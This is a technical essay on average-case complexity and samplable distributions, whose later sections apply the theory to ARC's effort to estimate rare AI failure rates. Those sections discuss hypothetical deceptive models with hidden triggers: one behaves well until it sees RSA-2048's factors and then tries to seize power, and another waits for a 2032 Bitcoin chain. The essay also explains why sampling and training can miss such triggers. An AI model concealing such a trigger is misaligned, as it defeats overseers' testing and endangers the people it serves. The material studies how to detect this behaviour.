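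Going the other way, from a sampler to probabilities, is much harder. A sampler turns random bits, called the seed, into an input, and the probability of $x$ is the share of seeds that lead to $x$. Running the sampler once is quick, but counting those seeds may not be. *Polynomial time samplable distributions* shows that computing these probabilities is exactly as hard as #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. Ben-David and colleagues note that the two classes of distribution differ if P ≠ NP.

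That leaves open whether every samplable distribution is at least close to a computable one, which would be good enough for most purposes. It can't be, if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on most inputs. Take a one-way function $f$ that turns $n$ bits into $n$ bits and never gives two inputs the same output. The sampler picks $x$ at random and outputs $f(x)$ together with the first few bits of $x$, where the number of bits is also random. Now suppose that some other distribution has probabilities we can compute, and that it gives each of these outputs at least a $1/n^c$ share of its true probability. Given $f(x)$, we could then find $x$ one bit at a time:

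1. Start with no bits of $x$.
2. Add a 0 and a 1 to each beginning found so far, and compute the probability of $f(x)$ together with each result.
3. Drop every result whose probability is too low, and repeat until there are $n$ bits.

The search always keeps the true beginning of $x$. For most values of $f(x)$, it can keep only polynomially many false beginnings, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The search would therefore invert $f$ efficiently, which is impossible if $f$ is one-way.

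The wider class also changes who finds the instances hard. With a computable distribution, anyone who sees an instance can work out a suitable seed for it, so the person who generated it has no advantage. With a samplable distribution, that person can know more than others do, as when someone multiplies two large random primes and publishes the product, already knowing the factors. Ben-David and colleagues describe this as the difference between generating problems that are hard for others and generating problems that are hard even for oneself.

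#### The case for samplable distributions

Impagliazzo and Levin accept that some samplable distributions are very strange, but they defend the class because it contains exactly the distributions that realistic algorithms can generate. For example, bookings, repairs and the weather produce an airline's scheduling problem in a limited time. If a computer with access to random bits could imitate those processes efficiently, the distribution of the airline's problems is samplable. This argument doesn't require anyone to calculate how likely a particular problem is, so it supports the samplable class and not the computable one.

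Samplable distributions have been useful elsewhere for the same reason. In *Extracting Randomness from Samplable Distributions*, Trevisan and Vadhan (2000) study how to turn an imperfect source of randomness into almost uniform bits without adding pure randomness. Earlier methods worked only if parts of the source were independent in a strong sense. Trevisan and Vadhan instead assume that an efficient process generated the source, which allows the bits to depend on one another in complicated ways.

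The argument assumes that "efficient" means polynomial time in the length of the instance. A short instance that took centuries of work to produce may not come from a samplable distribution in any useful sense, and some instances are the answers to other hard problems.

### From samplable instances to uniform ones

Impagliazzo and Levin proved that any problem complete for the computable distributions, such as Tiling, is also complete for the samplable ones. So if any NP problem is hard on average over some samplable distribution, Tiling is hard on average over its own simple distribution. This rules out the possibility that every NP problem is easy on average over computable distributions while some are hard over samplable ones. If that were the case, Levin's Tiling result would have missed the hard instances.

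Seeds are uniformly random, but a proof cannot simply use them as the new instances, because a seed may contain the answer. Suppose we give a solver the seed $p$ that produced $x$, instead of $x$ itself, and ask for a solution to $x$. If $x$ is the product of two primes, the solver can read the factors from the seed.

Their proof hides the seed and replaces $x$ with a short fingerprint, a bit string that a randomly chosen hash function computes from $x$. The fingerprint's length has to match the probability of $x$. Suppose seeds are 100 bits long and $2^{60}$ of them produce $x$, so $x$ has probability $2^{-40}$. The fingerprint is then 41 bits long. The new problem also specifies a random set of $2^{40}$ seeds. A solver has to find a seed in the set that produces an instance with this fingerprint, and also solve that instance.

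On average, one seed in the set produces $x$, and more than half of all such sets contain at least one seed that does. Any seed that produces a different instance matches the fingerprint with probability $2^{-41}$, so the expected number of false matches is at most 1/2. There is therefore a reasonable chance that $x$ is the only instance that fits, in which case a solution to the new problem also solves $x$. The new instance is almost uniformly random because a 41-bit fingerprint is about as rare as $x$ was.

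The proof needs the probability of $x$ to choose the length of the fingerprint, but there may be no feasible way to compute it. Impagliazzo and Levin instead guess a length between 1 and 100. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least about 1 in 400, and checking a proposed solution to $x$ is easy, so they repeat the procedure until it works.

The title of their paper claims that there are no better ways to generate hard instances than picking uniformly at random. This applies to NP as a whole. The proof moves from one problem to another, so a hard samplable distribution for SAT does not imply that uniformly random formulas are hard. Ben-David and colleagues wanted a natural problem, such as subset sum with uniformly random numbers, to be shown complete. (Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a given total.) The complete problems that Impagliazzo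 and Levin list, which include versions of graph colouring and matrix decomposition, are more specialised.

### Professor Grouse against Gauss

Levin ended his paper by comparing distributional problems to fair games between people who supply questions and people who supply answers. Impagliazzo turned this comparison into a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who is said to have embarrassed a teacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once. In the story, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for problems that Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class a correct answer afterwards, so he can use only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

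Whether Grouse can stump Gauss depends on facts that nobody has yet proved. If P = NP, a world that Impagliazzo calls Algorithmica, Gauss can solve any problem Grouse sets. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every samplable distribution, so hard instances exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month.

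In two further worlds, Grouse does better. If hard instances are easy to generate but there are no one-way functions, he can set problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. If one-way functions exist, he can pick a random $x$, ask the class to invert $f(x)$, and reveal $x$ at the end of the lesson.

Impagliazzo gives two reasons to doubt that Heuristica is as good as Algorithmica for people with practical problems to solve, even though the instances they face aren't deliberately chosen to be hard.

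Delays can compound. Suppose that solving a problem always takes twice as long as thinking it up. A first problem that took time $T$ to think up then takes $2T$ to solve. If its solution suggests a second problem, that one took $3T$ in total to produce and will take $6T$ to solve. Each further problem in the chain takes three times as long to solve as the one before, so the tenth takes nearly $40{,}000T$. In Algorithmica, the time to solve a problem would not depend on how the problem was produced.

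The argument that instances come from efficient processes has an exception in ordinary engineering, where people sometimes care about instances that no efficient process produces. For example, an engineer may want the smallest circuit that computes some function. In Heuristica, an algorithm can check, for most circuits, whether the circuit computes the function. But finding the smallest circuits seems to take exponential time, so they may not come from a samplable distribution, and the algorithm might fail on exactly these circuits.

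### The universal distribution

Li and Vitanyi studied a distribution that gives some weight to every pattern a computer could generate. Let $K(x)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. (No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of $2^{-K(x)}$ over all $x$ from exceeding 1.) The universal distribution is

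$$m(x)=2^{-K(x)}.$$

A string of a million zeros has a high probability because a short program can print it, whereas the results of a million coin flips have a tiny probability because almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

They proved that, under $m$, the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is of the same order as its worst-case time. Quicksort, for instance, is slow on sorted lists, which have a high probability because they are easy to describe, so its average time is of order $n^2$. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem is polynomial on average under $m$.

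The proof applies the same idea to an arbitrary algorithm. Let $x_n$ be the first input of length $n$ on which the algorithm runs longest, taking time $T(n)$. A short program can find $x_n$ by running the algorithm on every input of length $n$ and timing it. Since $x_n$ has a short description given $n$, it gets at least a fixed fraction $1/c$ of the probability that $m$ gives to inputs of that length. The average time is therefore at least $T(n)/c$.

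Li and Vitanyi acknowledge that the constant $c$ grows exponentially with the length of the shortest suitable description of the method for finding the slow inputs. If that description takes 1,000 bits, $c$ is about $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, and the theorem does not constrain any running time that could occur in practice.

Li and Vitanyi nevertheless argue that $m$ is a better guide to real inputs than the uniform distribution. If an algorithm generated the inputs, their true distribution is probably close to $m$, up to a constant that depends on the algorithm. But the program that finds $x_n$ is short but slow because it has to try all $2^n$ inputs, so there is no reason to expect an efficient process to produce $x_n$. The distribution $m$ isn't computable, let alone samplable. Li and Vitanyi ask whether some efficiently computable distribution could have the same effect on a limited class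 of algorithms.

### A hard distribution for every solver

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (2007), show that if no efficient randomized algorithm solves SAT on every input, then for each efficient randomized algorithm for SAT, there is a samplable distribution on which it often errs. The assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

The idea is easiest to see for a deterministic algorithm $A$, where P ≠ NP is enough. We can search for a satisfying assignment by fixing the variables one at a time and using $A$ to test whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable. Since $A$ is not always right, there are infinitely many lengths $n$ at which this search fails on some satisfiable formula. The statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length $n$ on which the search fails" has a proof that is easy to check, so we can write it as a SAT formula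 $\psi_n$ and run the search on $\psi_n$.

If the search on $\psi_n$ succeeds, the assignment it finds describes a satisfiable formula on which the search fails. Otherwise, $\psi_n$ is itself such a formula. The search fails either because $A$ wrongly rejects the formula at the start, or because $A$ accepts a formula at some step and then rejects both of the formulas that result from fixing the next variable. In the second case, the three answers contradict one another, so at least one is wrong. Choosing one of the three formulas at random gives a distribution on which $A$ errs at least a third of the time, and the whole procedure is efficient.

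For randomized algorithms, the original proof gives an error rate of nearly 1/6. Vereshchagin raises this to nearly 1/3 in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*.

The hard distribution depends on the algorithm. Cryptography would need a single samplable distribution that is hard for every efficient algorithm, and Gutfreund and colleagues stress that they have not found one. In Impagliazzo's story, Grouse can embarrass Gauss if he knows Gauss's method before he sets the problem and has enough time to carry it out himself. Gauss could then adopt a better method, and Grouse would need a new distribution. The result is therefore compatible with Heuristica, where every samplable distribution has an algorithm that handles it.

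### Algorithms that are fast on every samplable distribution

The slow inputs in Li and Vitanyi's proof have short programs that take exponentially long to run. If we count only fast programs, we get a distribution much closer to what efficient processes can produce. For a polynomial $p$, let $K^p(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $p(|x|)$ steps. The time-bounded universal distribution gives $x$ weight $2^{-K^p(x)}$.

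Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Computational Depth*, define the depth of a string as the difference

$$d(x)=K^p(x)-K(x),$$

which is how much longer a program has to be if it also has to be fast. A string is deep if it has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. The values below are for strings of 1,000 bits and ignore constants, such as the length of the code for a particular generator or algorithm.

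| String of 1,000 bits | Shortest program | Shortest fast program | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 10 bits | about 10 bits | near 0 |
| Coin flips | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | near 0 |
| A fast generator's output from a random 100-bit seed | about 100 | about 100 | near 0 |
| An input on which some algorithm is slowest | about 10 | up to about 1,000 | up to about 990 |

Antunes and colleagues prove that an algorithm is polynomial on average over the time-bounded universal distribution if and only if its running time on every input is at most exponential in that input's depth, up to a polynomial factor in the input's length.

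One direction takes only a line. Suppose the running time satisfies $t(x)\le (|x|\,2^{d(x)})^c$ for some constant $c$. Choosing $\varepsilon=1/c$ in Levin's definition gives

$$\sum_x 2^{-K^p(x)}\,\frac{t(x)^{1/c}}{|x|}\;\le\;\sum_x 2^{-K^p(x)}\,2^{K^p(x)-K(x)}\;=\;\sum_x 2^{-K(x)}\;\le\;1.$$

For the other direction, suppose the algorithm is polynomial on average, and consider the inputs of length $n$ that have $K^p(x)=k$ and take about $T$ steps. Each has weight $2^{-k}$, so there can be at most about $n2^k/T^\varepsilon$ of them, or Levin's sum would be too large. A program can list these inputs, so the position of $x$ in the list identifies it. Writing down the position takes about $k-\varepsilon\log_2 T$ bits, plus a small term for $n$ and the other quantities. $K(x)$ is therefore smaller than $K^p(x)$ by about $\varepsilon\log_2 T$, so an input can take a long time only if it is deep.

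To extend this to every samplable distribution, we need to know that a string with probability $2^{-k}$ under some efficient sampler also has a fast program of about $k$ bits. Levin's compression gives such a program when the distribution is computable. But a sampler may use far more than $k$ random bits to produce the string, and a $k$-bit program can't store them all. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) avoids this problem by assuming that certain problems are hard enough to yield pseudorandom bits, which can be generated from a short seed and work as well for the sampler as real random bits.

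Antunes and Fortnow, in *Worst-Case Running Times for Average-Case Algorithms* (2009), use the assumption that some problem solvable in exponential time needs more than subexponential memory at all but finitely many input lengths. Under it, the following two statements about an algorithm are equivalent:

- It is polynomial on average over every samplable distribution.
- For every polynomial $p$, its running time on every input $x$ is at most $2^{O(K^p(x)-K(x)+\log|x|)}$.

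An algorithm that meets this standard must be fast on all the shallow strings in the table, including the generator's output, whose hidden structure may be impossible to detect. It can take exponential time on the last string. Nobody can use the bound to predict how long the algorithm will take on a given input, because $K(x)$ is not computable.

The same sums show why samplable distributions give very little weight to the slow cases. Strings of depth $d$ or more have total weight at most $2^{-d}$ under the time-bounded universal distribution, so strings of depth 40 or more account for less than one part in a trillion. If we live in Heuristica and some SAT algorithm is fast on average over every samplable distribution, the formulas on which it is slow are all deep, and an efficient process will almost never produce one.

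## Can samplability decide which distribution to use?

A samplable distribution comes with a program that draws inputs from it. Attaching that program to the model turns every average over the distribution into an average over uniformly random bits. This is convenient for the theory, but it works equally well for every samplable distribution, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Attaching the sampler to the model

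Suppose a generator $g$ turns a string $s$ of $m$ random bits into an input. The probability of an input $x$ is the share of the $2^m$ seeds that $g$ turns into $x$. Grouping the seeds by the input they produce gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))]=\sum_x D(x)\,C(M(x))=\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_s C(M(g(s))).$$

The last expression is the average output, on uniform bits, of one larger program that runs $g$, then $M$, then $C$.

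This is why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can state its matching sampling principle for uniform bits and still cover structured inputs. ARC also considers a single estimator for a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program. This estimator would cover every architecture, since each architecture is a program that adds only a fixed number of bits to the description. A sampler is also a program, so the estimator would cover any model with any sampler attached, as long as the two together finish within a set number of steps.

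The reduction can also expose structure that the model alone doesn't contain. In the earlier circuit $(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3)$, with one fair coin setting all three bits, studying the gates alone gave 1/8 instead of the true 1/2. Attaching the generator $g(s)=(s,s,s)$ gives $(s\wedge s)\wedge(s\wedge s)$, which makes the correlation part of the wiring. An explanation that accounts for the reuse of $s$ then gets 1/2.

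### The generator needs an explanation too

In return, the explanation has to account for $g$ as well as $M$. This is easy if $g$ is a good pseudorandom generator, because no efficient model can exploit the difference between its outputs and random strings, so for most purposes one can ignore how it works. But a generator of realistic user requests might be a language model as large as $M$. The principle would then allow an explanation about twice as long, and the sampling that the estimator has to match would take about twice as much compute per input. ARC could probably accept that. The harder problem is that such a generator learned to write requests by training on real ones.

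In 2025, a commenter asked Matolcsi why ARC couldn't make the whole problem formal by using one neural network to turn Gaussian noise into inputs and another as the catastrophe detector. The rate of catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical quantity. Matolcsi agreed that this was part of the appeal of catastrophe detectors but doubted that it would help much, partly because of his earlier objections about outside tools and pre-training.

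He also objected that if the search simply looks for the best explanation of why the combined system never causes a catastrophe, it may use much of its compute explaining why the generator produces the inputs it does. The agent never had to learn the deep causes behind its inputs, so explaining the agent could take far more compute than training it.

The commenter replied that the developer had to train the generator anyway. If explaining a network during its training adds only a small factor to the compute, the same factor applies to the generator, and the total stays manageable. The commenter accepted that explaining any network that learns from real data was still a problem. Matolcsi agreed that his objection was not really separate from that one. His main point was that a formal distribution only moves the difficulty to the network that defines it, because something in the chain learned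 from real data.

The commenter's reply resolves the worry about the resources required, but Matolcsi is right about the difficulty that remains. The ARC researcher who conceded that realistic applications can't avoid empirical regularities had considered one possible exception, low probability estimation with a formal distribution and a formal detector, but did not find it compelling. The model would still have learned from real data, so the explanation would have to cover only what bears on the formal question rather than everything behind the model's low loss. It was also unclear whether even a purely formal event has an explanation free of empirical regularities, and few of the questions people care about are formal in this way.

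ARC's 2026 position changes the answer somewhat. Once training ends, the generator's weights are fixed numbers, so the generator and a model reading its output form a purely computational system, in which Christiano's narrower rule allows no brute facts. But ARC plans to build explanations by following the training, and the generator's training includes many brute facts.

Even a perfect explanation of the combined system describes behavior on the generator's requests, not the users'. If the two distributions differ by at most 0.1 percentage points in the probability they give to any event, the failure rates can still differ by 0.1 percentage points, which is a million failures in a billion requests. The ten million requests used to train a generator probably include none from a kind of user who sends one request in a billion. If the model fails only for that kind of user, the generator may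 never cause a failure, and a perfect explanation of the combined system would then predict none.

### All three candidates pass the test

Samplability does not settle the choice of $D$, because more than one serious candidate is samplable. The training data, taken as a finite list, are trivially samplable, because a program can store the list and pick a line at random. Deployment traffic comes from people and software working in limited time, so Impagliazzo and Levin's argument about realistic processes applies to it. A red team that turns random choices into prompts is a sampler, and so are most real attackers.

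Mixtures of samplable distributions are also samplable. For example, a program can flip a biased coin to decide whether to draw a logged request or an attack. Samplability doesn't determine whether attacks should make up one input in a million or half of them, although the failure rate may depend almost entirely on that proportion.

Complexity theorists never needed samplability to single out one distribution. They wanted to know whether hard problems arise anywhere in a realistic class of distributions, so a broad class was an advantage. A developer who needs one failure rate has to find a reason outside the theory for choosing one distribution from that class.

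### Demanding an explanation for every samplable distribution

One could instead require a bound on the failure rate to hold for every samplable distribution. For a single model, this is as strong as a worst-case guarantee, because a very fast program can sample a distribution that puts all its probability on one catastrophic input by always printing that input.

The theory avoids this collapse into the worst case by considering inputs of every length. Its samplers are fixed programs, and a fixed program can't store a separate bad input for each of infinitely many lengths. But a deployed model has a maximum input length, so a sampler can store any number of its bad inputs. Getting a requirement weaker than the worst case therefore means limiting the length of the sampler's program as well as its running time.

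There is a neat way to do this with a single distribution. Choose a program by flipping coins for its bits, run it for at most $t$ steps on further random bits, and use whatever it prints as the input. (As with the universal distribution, no valid program may be the beginning of another.) Call the resulting distribution $U$. A particular program of $k$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-k}$, so if that program samples from $D$ within the time limit, every event $A$ satisfies

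$$\Pr_D[A]\le 2^k\,\Pr_U[A].$$

$U$ is built like the earlier mixture of 20 forecasts, but with programs in place of forecasts, and it is itself samplable. It may be the closest complexity theory comes to a principled choice. If an explanation shows that a model fails on $U$ with probability at most $\tau$, then the model fails with probability at most $2^k\tau$ on any source with a $k$-bit program.

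The factor $2^k$ is too large for this guarantee to be useful in practice. For a 20-bit program it is about a million, so a failure rate of $10^{-12}$ on $U$ guarantees a rate of at most about $10^{-6}$ on the source. But nobody can describe human requests in 20 bits. For a 1,000-bit program the factor is about $10^{301}$, and for a one-gigabyte generator it has more than two billion digits. No estimated failure rate could be small enough to offset factors this large, and a developer would learn more from an ordinary log of requests.

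#### What carries over from the theory of running times

The theorem of Antunes and Fortnow concerns how long an algorithm runs. Applying it to explanations takes a further inference, which holds up only in part. Suppose an explanation gives wrong answers on a set $B$ of inputs, and $B$ has probability at most $\tau$ under $U$. An input whose shortest fast program has $k$ bits gets a probability of at least $2^{-k}$, so $B$ can contain at most $\tau 2^k$ such inputs. A slow program could list them all by running the model on every input and comparing the results with the explanation. It could then pick out any one of them by its position in the list, which takes about

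$$k-\log_2(1/\tau)$$

bits. The slow description is shorter than the fast one by $\log_2(1/\tau)$ bits, or about 100 bits if $\tau=10^{-30}$. So the inputs that the explanation gets wrong are deep.

The slow program needs the model's weights and the explanation. Complexity theory can ignore an algorithm's length because it stays fixed as inputs grow, but a network with a trillion parameters is far too long to ignore when the programs being compared differ by 100 bits. The inference therefore works only if $U$ is built from programs, both fast and slow, that can read the weights and the explanation without counting them toward program length. We can then conclude that the exceptions are deep relative to the model. A typical example is "the first input on which this model misbehaves", a short description that could take longer than the age of the universe to carry out.

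Gutfreund and colleagues showed that each efficient algorithm for SAT often errs on some samplable distribution, and this result also has a counterpart here. Suppose the context $c$ is a logical formula and the detector fires when the input satisfies it. Deciding whether the failure rate is exactly zero is then the same problem as SAT. So if SAT has no efficient randomized algorithm, each efficient method for certifying that a model never fails will often be wrong on some samplable distribution of contexts.

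The hard distributions don't refute the matching sampling principle. A formula with 100 variables and one satisfying assignment has an average of $2^{-100}$, so an estimator that answers 0 makes an error far too small for sampling to detect. The principle also allows a different explanation for each generator of contexts, because attaching a generator changes the program being explained. But the hard distributions do limit promises about failures too rare to sample, which are the failures ARC most wants to estimate.

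### Whose time limit

Efficient processes almost never produce deep inputs, which was reassuring for running times. For a model's failures, the reassurance depends on whose computing limits define "efficient", because an input that is deep for a developer with a month of computing time can be shallow for an attacker with ten years of it.

The world also computes on a scale that no developer can match. Bitcoin miners, for example, add a block to a public record about every ten minutes by searching for a number that gives the block a very unusual hash. Finding that number takes an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check the block almost instantly. Suppose the hypothetical model waiting for 2032 required a valid chain of blocks reaching that year. To produce one early, a red team would need to do roughly as much computation as all the miners will do between now and then. In 2032, a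 user could paste the chain into a prompt without doing any of that computation.

Setting the time limit to everything the world could compute would include such inputs. But the developer could then no longer sample from the class, and attaching the sampler to the model would produce a program too slow to run even once. The class also depends on the type of computer. The standard definition allows ordinary randomized algorithms, but a large quantum computer could efficiently generate some inputs that, as far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer can generate efficiently.

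### The factors of a published number

Christiano's example, which Matolcsi also discusses, is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048 and then tries to seize power. RSA Laboratories published RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, as a challenge, and nobody has made the primes public. Checking a proposed factor takes one division, so both the model and its testers can recognise the factors without being able to compute them.

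Estimating the failure rate over random guesses doesn't help much. If the two factors have 1,024 bits each, a random prime of that length is one of them with probability about $10^{-305}$. Matolcsi argues that a training signal this faint would be lost in the noise and would probably leave the model's plan unchanged. According to him, ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated form of low probability estimation, but had not proposed a solution.

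Strictly speaking, the dangerous distribution is samplable. A program of little more than 1,024 bits can print one of the factors almost instantly. That program is one of the many strings someone could type, but nobody knows which one. Under a definition that requires only that a sampler exist, this distribution still counts as easy.

| Source of inputs | Does a fast sampler exist? | Can the developer write it today? |
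|---|---|---|
| Logged training examples | Yes | Yes |
| New products of two primes, with their factors | Yes | Yes |
| Next year's requests | Plausibly | Only as a forecast |
| The factors of RSA-2048 | Yes, with a factor written in | No |
| A chain of Bitcoin blocks reaching 2032 | Yes, with the blocks written in | No |

Under the matching sampling principle, a sampler can likewise exist without being findable. ARC's "train and explain" version addresses this problem for explanations, but an analogous rule for samplers would not cover this example, because training can give a model the number and the ability to divide without the model or any person ever computing the factors.

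The Alignment Research Center therefore wants its family of distributions to include some that are intractable to sample, and gives RSA-2048 as the reason. Complexity theory restricts $D$ to distributions that are tractable to sample, but the Center wants a larger class because that restriction would leave out a trigger that a deceptive model might choose on purpose.

#### Describing an input without producing it

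One way to specify such a distribution is by a condition, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls a pseudo-input. Here the condition could be "the prompt contains a factor of RSA-2048". The risk then splits into two parts:

$$\Pr[\text{condition}]\times\Pr[\text{misbehaviour}\mid\text{condition}].$$

Over random primes, the first part is about $10^{-305}$, but the second is 1. An estimator that detected that the model's check is the same as the condition could compute the second part without finding a factor. The developer could then train against the second part instead of the product. How likely the condition is in deployment depends on progress in mathematics and computing.

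This seems to fit the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) standard of knowing as much as the model knows, since the model also has only the condition. It also fits one of the goals in *Returning to ARC*, answering questions that are intractable for sampling but should be straightforward for someone who understands how the model works. ARC has a related idea for the estimator's internal bookkeeping, which is that the estimator might track only moments instead of a full probability distribution. These moments could turn out to be impossible for any real distribution, which is allowed as long as nobody has found the inconsistency. The sum-of-squares method in optimisation works roughly like this. If the idea were extended to inputs, an adversary might supply moments compatible with "this number divides RSA-2048" without knowing the number.

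This is only a sketch. Somebody still has to think of the condition, or an algorithm has to extract it from the weights, where it might be stored in scrambled form. The Alignment Research Center also notes that a model could use a different sort of signal, such as a prediction about the future based on arcane sociological principles. A red team may not be able to write a precise test for such a prediction.

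### Three ways to avoid choosing one distribution

Other theorists have tried to get useful guarantees without choosing a single distribution, or while being clearer about what that choice involves. None of the three approaches below was designed to explain neural networks, so applying them here is again an inference.

#### Smoothed analysis

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems such as planning production under fixed limits, is fast in practice despite taking exponential time on some inputs. An adversary chooses the input $x$, and chance then adds a little Gaussian noise $z$ to its numbers. The measure of difficulty is

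$$\max_x\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[T(x+z)],$$

where $T$ is the running time. For one version of the simplex method, they proved that this grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with one over the size of the noise. The bad inputs exist, but they are so delicate that slight errors in the data destroy them.

For a model, we would replace $T$ with the catastrophe detector's output. This gives a family of distributions, one centred on each possible input, and the adversary picks the centre. This requirement is stricter than an average over any single distribution but weaker than the worst case.

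Noise is harder to define for text than for measurements. Suppose the noise flips each bit of an input independently with probability 1%. If the adversary submits a 1,024-bit factor of RSA-2048, the noise leaves it unchanged with probability $0.99^{1024}$, or about 1 in 30,000. The smoothed failure rate is at least that high, which is far more than $10^{-305}$. But finding the input on which to centre the noise still requires knowing the factor.

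A smoothed guarantee also requires inputs that actually contain noise. Measurements naturally contain errors, but an attacker can paste an exact string. The guarantee would therefore apply to a deployed model only if the developer added noise to every input, and changing 1% of the characters in a computer program would often break the program.

#### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities behave like market prices and improve over time so that no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

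This applies to every efficiently computable sequence of statements, so nobody has to choose a distribution over statements. If all the statements in a sequence are provable, the price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ approaches 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. If a tenth of the statements are true and no efficient method can predict which ones, as seems to be the case for distant digits of π, the prices approach 10%.

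Logical induction can assign probabilities to statements about inputs that nobody can produce. For example, each number in a sequence of hard-to-factor numbers could be paired with a model that misbehaves when given that number's factors. The statement "There is an input on which this model misbehaves" is easy to write down and provable in principle, so its probability must approach 1 along the sequence if the sequence is efficiently computable. In this respect, logical induction handles the factoring example better than any method that relies on a sampler.

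But the guarantee holds only in the limit. The prices can be wrong about any finite number of statements, and the criterion does not bound that number. A developer has one model to release and may not survive a single catastrophe, so eventual accuracy over an infinite sequence offers little protection. The algorithm in the paper is also far too slow to run on problems of practical size. It shows that requiring good estimates across all efficiently computable sequences is coherent, but it gives no bound for any particular day.

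#### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Vanessa Kosoy's work on optimal polynomial-time estimators (2016) keeps the distribution and builds it into the definition. Let $f$ be a function that may be infeasible to compute, and let $x$ come from a distribution $D$. An efficient estimator $P$ is optimal if every other efficient estimator $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[(P(x)-f(x))^2]\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[(Q(x)-f(x))^2]+\delta,$$

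where $\delta$ is a small allowance that shrinks as the inputs get longer. If $f(x)$ is a bit that no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance, always answering 1/2 is optimal. The definition thus makes precise the idea of a best guess for someone with limited computing time.

Of the three approaches, this is the closest to the matching sampling principle, which also averages a squared error over random contexts. The main difference is that ARC asks its estimator to match random sampling, while Kosoy asks for an estimator that no efficient competitor can noticeably beat. But Kosoy's condition has the same weakness for rare events. Let $f(x)$ be the model's average output in context $x$. If $f$ is 1 on less than a fraction $\delta$ of contexts and 0 on the rest, always answering 0 counts as optimal.

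Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator exists in certain cases, including when an efficient algorithm can sample inputs together with answers that are correct on average. This can be possible even when computing the answer from the input is hard. For example, multiplying known primes gives a number together with its factors. The labelled samples can then be used to compare candidate programs and keep the ones that do best. Good performance on the samples is good evidence of accuracy on $D$, but this method infers behaviour on unseen inputs from behaviour on seen ones, so it would not count as mechanistic in ARC's sense.

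Any two optimal estimators for the same problem must nearly agree on average over $D$, but they can disagree completely on inputs to which $D$ gives almost no probability, and both still satisfy the definition of optimal.
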